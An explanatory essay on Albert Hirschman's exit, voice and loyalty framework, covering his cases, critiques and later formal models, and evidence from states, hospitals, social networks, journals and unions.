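# Exit, voice and loyalty as checks on organizations and states

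## What are exit, voice and loyalty, and how do they correct failing institutions?

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described what people do when a firm, organization or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, their attachment to the institution, affects which they choose and how long they wait. Hirschman wrote for both economists and political scientists. Economists had studied customers who take their business elsewhere but paid little attention to complaint, while political scientists had studied voting, lobbying and protest but paid little attention to departure. By 2020 scholars had cited the book more than 30,000 times.

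*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* starts from the premise that every organization lapses now and then, often for accidental reasons. Hirschman thought most lapses could be repaired, so it was wasteful to let a failing firm go under and a better one take its place, as the economic theory of the time expected. A state, or the only hospital in a district, may also have no replacement. He was interested in how institutions recover from repairable lapses, which he called recuperation. To recover, an institution needs the people in charge to find out that something is wrong and to have a reason to fix it. Exit and voice can each provide both the information and the reason, and much of the book is about the conditions under which they don't.

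Exit includes withdrawing custom, work, money or support from an institution, as well as physically leaving it. Voice is any attempt to change an institution from within, from a minor complaint to a mass protest. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), a later dictionary entry, defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. Loyalty is an attachment that makes a member slower to leave. Some later authors use the same word for staying and accepting whatever happens. That is closer to silence, which means staying without complaint, whether from contentment, fear or lack of options.

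### The Nigerian railway

Hirschman traced the book to a puzzle he met in Nigeria in the 1960s while studying development projects. Trucks were taking traffic from the state railway, even bulky cargo such as peanuts, which grew in the north some 800 miles from the ports. A railway should have had the advantage at that distance. He could find local reasons why the trucks did well. But competition is supposed to correct inefficiency, and he could not at first explain why the railway's administrators left glaring inefficiencies alone for years while they lost customers to a competitor.

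Hirschman argued that the managers were fairly confident the national treasury would cover their deficits, so lost revenue did not hurt them much. The shippers who switched to trucks were the ones most upset by bad service, and he thought that without trucks they would have protested in a way the government would have found hard to ignore. He concluded that the ready alternative made reform less likely than a monopoly would have.

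The railway's service did not improve because its managers did not need the customers' money, and angry customers could switch to trucks instead of complaining. A private railway living on its freight charges would have felt the same departures at once, so this is not an argument against competition. Dependence is the degree to which those in charge need a given group's work, money, votes or obedience. Leverage is the group's ability to make those in charge worse off by leaving, stopping work or resisting. The shippers had an excellent exit but almost no leverage, because the railway's managers depended on the treasury. The case is only suggestive evidence, since nobody could observe the Nigerian railway without the trucks. Hirschman did think he saw the same weakness in other public enterprises that face competition, in transport and education.

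### How exit and voice work, and where they break

Exit corrects a firm through lost revenue. When quality drops, some customers notice and leave, and the fall in revenue prompts managers to find the fault and fix it before too many others go. This fails if nobody leaves, because revenue doesn't fall, or if everybody leaves at once, because the firm goes bankrupt before anyone has found the fault. Hirschman concluded that a firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, who warn managers by leaving early, and inert customers, who keep buying while the fault is being fixed.

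Competition can also weaken exit as a check when several suppliers are equally bad. Hirschman (1980) recalled this case in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, an essay first published in 1974. If each of three carmakers loses 5,000 disgusted buyers a year and gains 5,000 from its rivals, sales stay flat at all three, and their sales managers have no reason to worry about the buyers who leave.

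Even when managers notice exit, they learn little from it. When sales fall, they know something is wrong but have to guess whether the cause is the price, the product or the staff. Someone who complains can name the fault, and can do so before the organization has lost any money. People who cannot leave can also complain.

Voice takes time and effort, and sometimes courage. Any benefit usually goes to everyone, including those who kept quiet, so each member is tempted to let others do the complaining, which economists call free riding. Even when a complaint reaches the right person, that person needs a reason to act. Sometimes managers act because they want to do the job well and hadn't known about the problem. Otherwise the complainers need leverage, such as a threat to leave, a strike, a vote or a scandal. Voice can also be overused, because members who constantly harass managers may use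 up the time and goodwill needed to fix the problem.

Hirschman later generalized this point in a follow-up essay, where he argued that every organization has upper and lower limits for both exit and voice. Above some level of exit it disintegrates, and above some level of voice it is too disrupted to function. Below some minimum of each, its leaders get no feedback and its performance declines. He gave no way to measure these limits, so the idea is more useful as a warning against extremes than as a guide to how much of each an organization should have.

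### Why the most demanding members go first

Customers who care least about a product leave first when its price rises, but those who care most may leave first when its quality falls. Hirschman thought this reversal caused much of the damage in cases like the railway.

A hypothetical public school serves 100 families with one child each. Its quality falls from 10 to 7 on some scale, while a nearby private school offers quality of 10 for $5,000 a year. The families differ in how much they value a point of quality and in how much they complain when quality falls.

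| Families | Number | Value of one point of quality | Loss when quality falls from 10 to 7 | Complaints per family per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 10 | $2,000 | $6,000 | 6 |
| Middling | 30 | $800 | $2,400 | 1 |
| Relaxed | 60 | $200 | $600 | 0 |

Only the demanding families lose more than the $5,000 it would cost to leave, so only they go. Enrolment falls by 10 percent, but complaints fall by two thirds, from 90 a year to 30. The middling families will not pay $5,000 to leave until quality has dropped by more than 6.25 points in total, so it can fall from 7 to just under 4 before anyone else leaves.

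The school could instead have failed on price. If it had stayed at quality 10 but begun to charge $1,000 a year, with a free school of quality 7 nearby, all 60 relaxed families would have left, because they value the three points of quality they would lose at $600. All the demanding parents would have stayed.

The reversal depends on a better and more expensive alternative being available. Where a school is already the best in the area, unhappy parents have nowhere better to go, so they stay and push for improvements. Hirschman concluded that institutions at the top tend to keep their most energetic critics, while those in the middle tend to lose theirs to the top, so the gap between them may widen.

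How the head of the school interprets the departures depends on how the school is funded. If the budget follows the pupils at $8,000 each, losing ten of them costs the school $80,000, a tenth of its budget, and somebody will want to know why they left. If the district pays a fixed $800,000 regardless of enrolment, spending per remaining pupil rises to about $8,900. Classes are smaller and the letters have mostly stopped, so the head may well think the school is improving.

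Hirschman called an institution in this comfortable position a lazy monopoly. Unlike the textbook monopolist, who wants to keep every customer and profit as much as possible from them all, a lazy monopolist has no great ambition to grow or to profit, and welcomes a little competition because it takes away the troublesome customers. Hirschman saw something similar in Latin American politics, where rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. He described the region's generous tradition of asylum as almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

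Hirschman's best-known criticism of his fellow economists also concerned schools. Milton Friedman, the economist who championed school vouchers, wanted parents to be able to express their views directly, by moving their children, instead of through cumbersome political channels. Hirschman remarked that someone with less training in economics might suppose that the direct way to express a view is to express it. If money follows the pupil, as it does with a voucher, the ten departures do put pressure on the school. Hirschman replied that this pressure matters less than the loss of the parents most willing to fight. How much less is an empirical question, so the numbers above don't settle the disagreement.

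### What loyalty does

Loyalty delays the exit of demanding members. Suppose each of the ten demanding families values its attachment to the public school at $2,000 a year. They now leave only when the loss in quality exceeds $7,000, which happens when quality falls below 6.5. At a quality of 7, they are still at the school and sending 60 complaints a year, so the head has some time to act on them.

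In Hirschman's account, loyal members stay because they expect that somebody, perhaps themselves, can turn the organization around. They complain because they want to make that happen, not from attachment alone. He also noticed that loyalty does the most good where it looks least rational. When two clubs are nearly identical, members have little reason to stay with one that has declined slightly, but without some loyalty the smallest decline would empty it.

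Too much loyalty spoils the effect, though. If the ten families would never leave, a head who cares only about the budget can ignore their letters. They have the most influence when they are reluctant to leave but everyone knows that they eventually might. An available exit can therefore weaken voice, by letting members avoid the work of complaining, or strengthen it, by giving weight to the complaints of those who stay. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (James and John, 2021), a study of public health services, framed these effects as rival hypotheses, one that more exit options reduce voice and the other that voice is lower when people have no choice of provider.

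Hirschman thought that voice could sometimes work without the threat of exit. A standard model of elections places parties and voters on a line from left to right. It predicts that a party will chase voters in the center, who might defect, and ignore its most extreme supporters, who have nowhere else to go. Hirschman pointed to two counterexamples, the Republicans' nomination of Barry Goldwater for president in 1964 and the Democrats' nomination of George McGovern in 1972. In both cases, the supporters with nowhere else to go had put more energy into the party than anyone else and had won the nomination for their candidate. Both candidates then lost by a landslide, which suggests that voters in the center could still leave and did. In later game-theoretic models, a complaint has force mainly when the complainer could credibly leave.

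### Objections and revisions

The political philosopher Brian Barry was the most thorough early critic of Hirschman's book. In *Review Article*, Barry (1974) examined the book's internal logic and objected, among other things, that Hirschman had treated two decisions as one. A member decides whether to leave or stay, and also whether to speak or keep quiet. The member can therefore leave quietly, leave with a public protest, stay and speak, or stay in silence. Hirschman's basic choice between exit and voice covers only two of these four possibilities.

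The school's complaints fall from 90 to 30 only if the departing parents stop complaining, and they might not. They still pay local taxes and vote, and one of them may write a furious letter to the newspaper when they leave. It is even more important not to misread the parents who remain. Sixty families in the example say nothing, and a head who takes this for contentment could be badly wrong. Some may be satisfied, but others may fear how the teachers will treat their child, or have given up.

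Barry also objected to loyalty, which he called an "ad hoc equation-filler". If a member stays with a declining organization when a better one is open, Hirschman can say the member was loyal, and if the member leaves, he can say the loyalty was too weak. Because the explanation fits either outcome, it can't predict which will happen. This is a good objection, and it also applies to the $2,000 of attachment in the example, unless attachment can be measured before the family chooses. Other critics added that loyal people are sometimes the last to criticize, so loyalty can produce silence as readily as voice.

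Hirschman conceded in his dictionary entry that exit and voice are not mutually exclusive, and he returned to the question after 1989, when emigration and protest in East Germany grew together. His 1974 essay revised a different point. He had come to think that he had argued for voice too timidly, because he had treated voice as always costly and exit as nearly free.

The wave of protest in the United States in 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, changed Hirschman's mind about how burdensome voice is. People plainly did not experience the protests as a chore. Hirschman explained that when people strive for a public cause, the striving is hard to separate from achieving the goal. Taking part in a movement for a policy is the next best thing to getting the policy, and people can be certain that they took part even when the result is uncertain.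 Nobody knows how much protest will be enough, so each participant can also believe that their own contribution might tip the balance. At such moments free riding loses its appeal because people want to take part.

It follows that voice should be more common where a public interest is at stake. A food product that starts to taste worse will lose customers quietly, while a health hazard in it will cause an outcry. Hirschman's evidence came from shareholders, who traditionally sold their stock if they disliked the management. He saw no great change in that in ordinary matters of profit. But when campaigners raised pollution and racial discrimination, as Campaign G.M. did at General Motors in 1970 and 1971, large universities generally chose to hold their shares and press the company instead. The investors and the ease of exit were the same in both cases and only the issue differed, but this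 is a single episode from an unusually political time.

He added a second kind of case, such as day care, in which the producers themselves don't know how to do the job well. Parents can hardly judge the quality of day care, and providers are still working out what good care is. Providers can learn from detailed complaints, but they learn almost nothing when parents leave without explanation. By the same reasoning, a patient with a routine dental problem may as well change dentists, but someone with a vague and persistent illness is probably better off staying with one doctor and talking.

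Exit can mean a large loss even for people who feel no loyalty. A manufacturer may spend years teaching a supplier to make a special part, and both lose that investment if they split up. This gives them good reason to settle disagreements by talking, and some merge. Hirschman saw such mergers as a way of making voice routine, because the two sides keep quarreling but now do so inside one firm, with an executive to settle their disputes. He compared this to marriage, where a psychotherapist takes the executive's place.

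In the essay, Hirschman also looked at exit and voice from the ruler's side, and proposed what he half-seriously called a theorem. A ruler may want to stop people from leaving, stop them from speaking, and limit repression, but can control only two of the three. Fidel Castro restricted voice and limited repression, so he had to let hundreds of thousands of Cubans leave. Stalin shut off both exit and voice, and repression grew beyond what anyone had planned. His successors kept the borders closed while easing repression, and got more open dissent than they wanted. Hirschman warned against making too much of this. The Cuban arrangement worked because many Cubans could imagine living in Miami, and where people cannot picture a life abroad, permission to leave will do little to quiet them.

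### Early tests

Hirschman predicted that people who find it hard to leave will speak up more. In 1966, before his book was published, the political scientists John Orbell and Toru Uno surveyed residents of Columbus, Ohio, about neighborhood problems and what they planned to do about them. Black residents were more likely to turn to voice than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman attributed this to housing segregation, which made it harder for black residents to move. The finding fits his theory, but the survey recorded only what people intended to do, and black and white Americans in 1966 had other reasons to differ in their politics.

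In *Exit, voice and loyalty*, Dowding, John and colleagues (2000) reviewed how researchers in different fields had extended and tested the book's ideas in the thirty years since it appeared. They found some advances in this wider research but judged the results "somewhat disappointing", given how perceptive the original idea was. They attributed this to the scheme being more complicated than it looks. Exit and voice each cover several different acts, loyalty can rest on different foundations, and a study that lumps them together has no clear prediction to test.

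Two of the reviewers, Dowding and John, then tried to improve on the model in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*. They divided exit into moving house, switching to a private provider and switching between public ones, and voice into private complaint, voting and collective action. They tested seven hypotheses drawn from these categories in an online survey about local public services, and later followed British citizens for five years in a panel study. Simmons, in a *Book Review* for the London School of Economics, welcomed the panel study as a successful extension of the original model. The distinctions matter in practice because a mother who moves her son to a private school can still vote for the council that runs the public one, but loses that vote if the family moves to another town.

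## When does a complaint force a change?

Hirschman mostly had accidental lapses in mind, which managers might gladly fix once somebody told them. But the people in charge often know what they are doing and gain from it. A king who raises taxes to build a palace already knows that taxpayers dislike it, so a complaint will change his mind only if ignoring it would leave him worse off. Two game-theoretic models set out when it would, and their answers differ in places from Hirschman's and from each other.

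### Bargaining with the people in charge

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, reduced the conflict between citizens and their leaders to one number, a policy x between 0 and 1. It could be the share of tax revenue that a king spends on the public instead of the palace. Citizens get x and leaders get 1 − x. If the citizens leave, they get q_C, their exit value, and the leaders get q_L. Gehlbach assumed that q_C and q_L add up to less than 1, so exit always wastes something and there is always a policy that both sides prefer to exit.

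The citizens move first and decide whether to organize, which costs them w. If they don't organize, the leaders make a single offer, and the citizens stay or go. The leaders know that people will stay for anything at least as good as leaving, so they offer exactly that:

x = q_C

Organized citizens can bargain. The two sides share 1 if the citizens stay and only q_C + q_L if they go, so they have a surplus of 1 − q_C − q_L to divide. Gehlbach assumed an equal split, in which each side gets what it would have had after a departure plus half the surplus. For the citizens this comes to:

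x = q_C + (1 − q_C − q_L)/2 = (1 + q_C − q_L)/2

Organizing is worthwhile when this bargain, minus the cost of organizing, w, is better than the offer of q_C. This requires w < (1 − q_C − q_L)/2, so w must be less than half the surplus.

Suppose citizens would get 0.2 by leaving, leaders would get 0.1 without them, and organizing would reduce the citizens' payoff by 0.1. If the citizens organize, they get 0.55 from the bargain, or 0.45 after that reduction. They would get only 0.2 by keeping quiet, so they organize. Each later row of the table changes one of the three numbers.

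| Case | q_C | q_L | w | Citizens get if silent | Citizens get if organized, after cost | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Organize |
| Better exit | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Stay silent |
| Leaders need them less | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Stay silent |
| Costlier voice | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Stay silent |

The last three rows have the same amount of protest, but citizens get 0.8 in one of them and 0.2 in the other two. Gehlbach concluded that researchers can learn little just from how many people leave or protest, and that they should look at the policy the leaders end up choosing.

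The second row also shows that, in the model, both sides of an old disagreement are right. Hirschman feared that easy exit would weaken voice, while other scholars had noticed that governments listen most carefully to people who can leave, such as owners of mobile capital. When q_C rises by 0.1, organized citizens get 0.05 more because their threat to leave has improved. Unorganized citizens get the full 0.1 more, since the leaders must match the value of leaving and the citizens don't have to share the gain. A better exit therefore strengthens people who have already organized but reduces the reward for organizing. With the other numbers as in the base case, citizens stop organizing once q_C passes 0.7, so they lose their voice but get a better policy.

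In the third row, the leaders depend less on the citizens. Unorganized citizens get the same as before, which is only the value of leaving. Organized citizens do worse because the leaders now lose little by walking away from the talks, and when q_L is above 0.6, the citizens no longer bother to organize. AI that could do the work of people who left would raise q_L.

Gehlbach gave the example of Russia in the 1990s, where workers often went months without pay and didn't strike. The arrears were concentrated among employers who dominated their local labor market and had little to fear from losing workers. The example isn't a clean test of the model, because workers in a town with one big employer presumably also had poor alternatives, which the model treats as a reason to organize.

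The fourth row shows why leaders like to make voice harder. By raising w from 0.1 to 0.4, they silence the citizens again and increase their own share from 0.45 to 0.8. A ruler who can easily watch everyone may be able to do this without many arrests. In Gehlbach's model, leaders always gain from making voice harder if it takes little enough effort, but making exit harder can backfire. At a q_C of 0.72, the citizens are silent and the leaders keep 0.28. If the leaders make leaving slightly harder, lowering q_C to 0.68, the citizens organize and the leaders keep only 0.21. Castro's choice to let people leave while restricting voice fits this pattern.

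Nobody leaves in this model, because the leaders know exactly how much it takes to keep people and everyone wants the same thing. Gehlbach acknowledged these simplifications. He also assumed that citizens organize whenever it would benefit them as a group, so free riding enters the model only as part of w.

### Loyalty as a tax or a subsidy

Barry complained that Hirschman's loyalty was little more than a reluctance to leave, when the word normally suggests a commitment to making things better. Gehlbach's model can represent both. Reluctance to leave lowers q_C, which he called an exit tax, while commitment to improvement lowers w, which he called a voice subsidy.

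An exit tax can produce voice, as Hirschman said, but it leaves the members worse off. Suppose the silent citizens with an exit value of 0.8 become attached to their country, which lowers the value of leaving to 0.65. They now organize and get 0.775 from the bargain, or 0.675 after subtracting the effort of organizing. Before, they got 0.8 without organizing. The leaders offer them less because they are less likely to leave.

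A voice subsidy helps people who already organize or are close to doing so. If commitment lowers the cost of organizing from the base case of 0.1 to 0.05, the citizens end up with 0.5 instead of 0.45. If it lowers the cost from 0.5 to 0.4, nothing changes, because organizing still isn't worth it. Gehlbach suggested that researchers could tell whether loyalty works as a voice subsidy or an exit tax by looking at how leaders treat loyal members. If leaders treat them poorly, it is probably an exit tax.

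The $2,000 of attachment in the school example was an exit tax, and it seemed to be a good thing there. That result differs from Gehlbach's because the head of the school might want to fix it, while Gehlbach's leaders want to keep as much as they can. Whether loyalty helps loyal members depends a good deal on which kind of leader they have.

### Whom the government can afford to lose

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) begins one step later, after the government has taken something from a citizen, such as tax money or a civil right. The model sets the value of what was taken at 1. The citizen can leave, complain or stay silent, and can still leave if the government ignores a complaint. Clark and colleagues use "loyalty" to mean staying and accepting the loss, which is silence in Hirschman's scheme.

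E is the citizen's exit value and c is the cost of voice. L is what the government gains from keeping the citizen, for instance through votes, work or investment.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen leaves without speaking | E | 1 |
| Citizen stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| Citizen speaks, government gives way | 1 − c | L |
| Citizen speaks, government ignores it, citizen leaves | E − c | 1 |
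| Citizen speaks, government ignores it, citizen stays | −c | 1 + L |

The game is solved backward, starting with the citizen's final choice. A citizen whose complaint has failed will leave only if leaving is better than staying, which requires E to be above 0. If E is 0 or less, the government can ignore the complaint and keep both the benefit and the citizen, so it always does. If E is above 0, the government can give way and get L, or ignore the complaint, lose the citizen and get 1. It gives way only if L is greater than 1. Clark and colleagues call a government dependent on the citizen if L is greater than 1, and autonomous otherwise.

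Suppose that E is 0.3, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5. The government gets 1.5 by giving way and 1 by holding out, so it gives way. The citizen can foresee this, so they complain and end up with 0.8.

Now let L fall to 0.5, perhaps because the government has found oil or because AI can do the citizen's job. Giving way would bring the government 0.5, and holding out still brings it 1. A citizen who complained would be ignored and then leave with 0.1, so the citizen does better to leave at once with 0.3. The citizen has lost 0.5 and the government no longer receives complaints, even though leaving is worth as much as before and complaining is no harder.

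People with a good exit option can therefore leave, but they don't change the policy if the organization or state doesn't depend on them. The shippers on the Nigerian railway were in this position. In this model, citizens achieve even less when the government depends on them but they have no credible exit. If E is −0.1 and L is 1.5, the government gets 2.5 by ignoring the citizen and 1.5 by giving way, so a government can badly need people and still mistreat them.

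Some people leave even though their complaint would succeed. If E is 0.9, the citizen prefers leaving to the 0.8 that a successful complaint would bring. Clark and colleagues consider it tragic when wealthy parents who could have forced a public school to reform send their children to a private one. The ten demanding families in the school example may have been in that position.

A government depends on some groups more than others, so it may need its bankers but not its farmers. Clark and colleagues don't consider responsiveness good in itself, because what the government took away may have been one group's unfair advantage over everyone else.

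The two models predict different outcomes for people with nowhere to go. In Gehlbach's base case, organized citizens with an exit value of 0 can still bargain their way to 0.45, because the leaders would be much worse off without them. In the model of Clark and colleagues, the same people get nothing, because the government knows they won't leave. The results differ because Gehlbach assumed that citizens leave when talks fail, while Clark and colleagues asked whether they really would. This stricter test probably fits one angry taxpayer better than an organized movement that can commit its members to walking out.

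### Why silence is hard to read

Clark and colleagues added an opening move in which the government decides whether to take the benefit at all. A dependent government would have to hand back what it took from citizens with credible exits, so it does better not to take it. It takes only from people who can't leave, while an autonomous government takes from everyone. Under a dependent government, citizens with credible exits therefore never have to complain.

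The most powerful people in a country may therefore be among the quietest. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s, and whose motto translates as "To be, not to be seen". They also quote Margaret Thatcher's remark that being powerful is like being a lady, because anyone who has to tell people about it isn't. They think she was only half right, because the powerless are quiet too, expecting that complaints would be ignored and leave them worse off.

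This makes influence hard to study, because a researcher who counts lobbying visits will miss the groups that never needed to visit. But the argument can also be applied where the threat of exit had no effect. A government might keep taxes on capital low for its own reasons, and the Wallenbergs would look just as quiet. To show that their ability to leave mattered, a researcher would need to see policy change when leaving became easier or harder.

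A government may depend on its citizens even when few of them complain. Until 1989, most observers thought the East German government was stable and fairly independent of its citizens. In May of that year Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a credible way out for the first time since 1961. Mass protests followed, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. Clark and colleagues infer that the government had depended on its citizens all along and had been able to ignore them because they were trapped. They warn against assuming that the governments of China and North Korea don't need their people merely because few complain.

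Nobody in the extended game would complain if everyone were fully informed, so the complaints we see must arise because people or governments are unsure about each other. This uncertainty can help people who have no exit, because the government may mistake them for people who have one. Suppose L is 1.5 and the government can't tell whether the protesters would leave. It gets 1.5 if it gives way, 1 if it ignores them and they leave, and 2.5 if it ignores them and they stay, so it should give way if it thinks the chance of their leaving is above two thirds. If L were 4, any chance above one quarter would be enough.

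Academic journals offer a rare look at these decisions because a publisher usually owns the title, while the editors, who can quit, hold much of its reputation. In *Owning What Can Quit*, Cumming (2026) built a similar model, in which an owner who wants to replace an editor backs down if the board can credibly leave and take enough of the journal's reputation with it. He coded all 57 mass resignations of editors that the website Retraction Watch recorded between 2015 and 2026. In 19 of them the owner had replaced an editor, and none of those owners reversed the decision after the board resigned. Only three of the 57 owners gave way afterwards, each over individual papers, where they had little at stake. The one documented case of an owner withdrawing an editor's appointment, at the *European Law Journal* in 2018, came before the board resigned.

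This fits the idea that a threat works only before people carry it out. But the list includes only boards that resigned, so it leaves out most of the disputes in which a threat succeeded, and one known case is little evidence of how many there were.

Cumming also points out that leaving can itself need organizing, which both political models take for granted. An editor who quits alone takes very little of the journal's reputation, and each editor may wait to see whether the others will go. Among publisher-owned journals, boards with ties to a scholarly society were 43 percentage points more likely to start or announce a rival journal than boards without them. A society that promises to support the new journal makes it safer for the editors to leave together.

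### People with no way out

In *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), the political scientist Leonard Schoppa objected that models of this kind had lost Hirschman's best idea. Hirschman expected people to speak up because they could not leave. In Clark and colleagues' model, such people have no influence, which Schoppa thought was wrong for much of politics.

Schoppa's main example, taken from the political scientist Luis Medina, is a dictator considering whether to raise the price of water fivefold. People can't stop drinking water, and most can't get it anywhere else. Because everyone is in the same trouble, each person has reason to expect others to protest, and once enough people expect it, a protest can grow very quickly. Schoppa also cited a count of at least nineteen countries where protests had followed attempts to raise gasoline prices since 2006. The count leaves out price rises that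 people accepted quietly, so it doesn't show how likely such protests are.

People who rarely move also get to know their neighbors, which makes organizing easier. Schoppa concluded that governments respond to exit when leaving is very easy and to voice when it is impossible. He thought institutions respond worst in between, where people have just enough choice to lose interest in organizing, but leaving is too difficult or too rare to worry anyone in charge.

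In Gehlbach's model, a better exit always leaves citizens better off. But it could leave them worse off if exit also made organizing harder. Suppose people whose exit is worth 0 organize and bargain for 0.45. Organizing reduces their payoff by 0.1, so they keep 0.35. Then an exit worth 0.2 appears, and as neighbors begin to leave, organizing becomes harder and would reduce their payoff by 0.4. They give up on organizing and get 0.2, and they stay worse off than before until leaving is worth more than 0.35. So Schoppa's claim depends heavily on how much exit damages people's ability to organize.

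Schoppa aimed the argument partly at the political theorist Mark Warren, who wanted public funding to give everyone, not only the rich, a choice of schools and health services. Schoppa doubted that a hospital would change because one patient left when others were waiting for the place. It might even be pleased to lose a patient who is expensive to treat. In many areas, a few schools or one regional hospital chain provide most of the options, which is the middle zone again.

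Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, found a similar danger with a different cause in a model of federations. Member governments enforce the rules by punishing those that break them, for example with trade barriers, but punishment hurts every member. A member that could do tolerably well outside the federation may leave rather than endure it. The members must then use milder punishments, so more of them cheat and the federation produces less for all of them. In her model, an exit option helps only if it is better than membership in a federation that works well.

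How persuasive Schoppa's view is compared with that of Clark and colleagues depends first on what the government knows. Clark and colleagues assume that it already knows how its policy affects people and who could resist. Schoppa assumes that the ruler has to find out. The ruler might double the price of water, then triple it, and pull back at the first sign of unrest. In that case, complaints can change policy long before anyone could overthrow the government.

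The two sides also differ over how far rulers and citizens want the same things. Schoppa described both formal models as zero-sum. Gehlbach's is not strictly so, because leaders and citizens both lose if people leave, but every gain for citizens who stay is a loss to their leaders. Schoppa pointed out that even a greedy ruler doesn't want farmers to eat their seed corn, because then there will be nothing to tax next year, so such a ruler wants to hear when taxes are too high. Elected governments have more reason to listen, because they want voters to be content at the next election.

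Clark and colleagues set aside the question of how people come to organize and studied what happens once a group has formed. For Schoppa, that question is central to politics, and a lack of exit has its effect by influencing how people come to organize.

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "exit". Clark and colleagues include voting for the opposition, so an angry voter who could never afford to emigrate may still have a credible exit in their sense. More substantially, their model gives protesters no way to keep up the pressure. They assume that voice lowers the government's payoff by the same amount whether or not it gives way, so this loss never affects its choice. But if protesters block the roads until the government gives way, and the extra disruption from holding out would lower its payoff by more than 1, it should give way even to people who can't leave.

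Schoppa drew his curves from reasoning and called for studies to test them. *The Politics of Exit* (Sellars 2026) offers some of the best evidence so far, from a century of Mexican history. According to a University of Oxford summary, peasants organized more and the government redistributed more land when emigration became harder, and both fell when it became easier. The ease of emigration changed in different places at different times, for reasons unrelated to local land politics, which makes the result more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. Sellars argues that emigration discouraged even people who could not leave from organizing, because they no longer expected their neighbors to join in. Schoppa's middle zone depends on this link between exit and organizing.

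Being unable to leave didn't guarantee that people's complaints would succeed, however. In *Seminar Summary*, Frim-Abrams reports from a talk by Sellars that Mexican peasants could petition the state for land, and that reform picked up in the 1930s after the crash of 1929 closed off emigration. In El Salvador, which Sellars also studied, peasants who organized faced serious threats of repression and had no comparable state process for settling the conflict.

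## How well do customers and employees keep firms in check?

Firms depend on their customers' money and their employees' work, so exit should be a stronger check on them than on states. It does seem to work when customers can see what they are getting and can leave individually. It works less well when leaving is only worthwhile if others leave too. Employees have more to lose by leaving than most customers do, and their leverage varies greatly with how hard they are to replace.

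### Patients who can choose their hospital

In 2006 the English National Health Service began offering patients who needed planned treatment a choice of several hospitals. The government fixed the price of each treatment and paid whichever hospital the patient chose, so hospitals had to compete on quality. But the reform gave a real choice only to patients with several hospitals nearby. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by the economists Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, therefore compared how death rates changed in areas with many competing hospitals and in areas where one or two dominated. Where the market was 10 percent less concentrated, the reform lowered deaths within 30 days of a heart attack by about 3 percent. Patients also went home sooner, and hospitals spent no more.

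Critics objected that people having a heart attack don't choose a hospital. The economists had picked heart attacks partly for that reason, since it meant a hospital couldn't improve its figures by attracting healthier patients. They treated the death rate as a sign of how well the whole hospital was run. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether patients moved toward better hospitals. Gaynor, Propper and Stephan Seiler studied this in *Free to Choose?* (2016), using heart bypass surgery, which patients can plan. After the reform, patients paid more attention to a hospital's death rate when choosing, and hospitals responded by improving.

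Competition had done harm in the same health service in the 1990s. Hospitals then negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought their services, and these buyers could see waiting times but not death rates. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that hospitals facing more competition cut their waiting times at the expense of aspects of care that buyers couldn't see, and more of their heart attack patients died.

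Despite Schoppa's doubts, the 2006 reform suggests that hospitals care about losing a patient if the money leaves too. On the Nigerian railway, the money did not leave with the customers. Schoppa's doubts still hold for areas with one hospital chain, where the reform had the least effect.

### Users who would prefer to leave together

People may stay on a social network they dislike because leaving means losing contact with those who remain, whereas a patient who changes hospitals loses little if everyone else stays.

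In an experiment for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $59. But users would pay an average of $28 to have everyone's accounts, including their own, deactivated at the same time. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10.

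Many users wished the product didn't exist and used it because their friends did, so a company that looked only at the $59 would wrongly conclude that they valued it highly. Whatever they thought of the service, they had little to gain by leaving while others stayed. The experiment shows how a firm can keep almost all its customers without satisfying them, though it covered only students over four weeks and may not describe older users or a permanent closure.

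Two kinds of rules are meant to make it easier for users to leave a service. Data portability rules let users take their records with them. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to a machine-readable copy of their data, and since 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to provide continuous access to it. Interoperability rules require services to connect to each other, so that a user of one can still reach the users of another, as with email.

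Portability can work well when people stay because leaving would mean losing something of their own. Until 1993, an American business that changed telephone companies had to give up its toll-free number, which it might have printed on every package and truck. The Federal Communications Commission then made the numbers portable. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI cut their margins on toll-free contracts afterward. Customers who never switched also benefited, much as unorganized citizens in Gehlbach's model gain when leaving becomes more attractive to them.

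A student who leaves TikTok can download their videos, but losing touch with friends who stay is a much bigger problem. Interoperability would help more, because the student could leave without their friends and still keep in touch with them. The Digital Markets Act requires it for large messaging services but not for social media feeds. In November 2025, WhatsApp began connecting European users to two small rivals, BirdyChat and Haiket. Connecting services also makes data harder to protect, because messages and contacts pass through more companies, each of which has to keep them safe.

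### Unions and quitting

Workers can often tell what is wrong with a firm before its customers can. But a worker who complains alone risks being labeled a troublemaker, and one who quits loses a salary.

The economist Richard Freeman applied Hirschman's scheme to trade unions around 1980. Without a union, a worker with a grievance mostly has to quit or put up with it. A union gives the worker a formal procedure for complaints, with an outside arbitrator if the two sides can't agree. Freeman found that union members quit less and stayed longer than nonunion workers with the same wages and other characteristics. Most of the estimates in his 1984 book with James Medoff, *What Do Unions Do?*, put the quit rate of union members between a third and two thirds below that of comparable nonunion workers.

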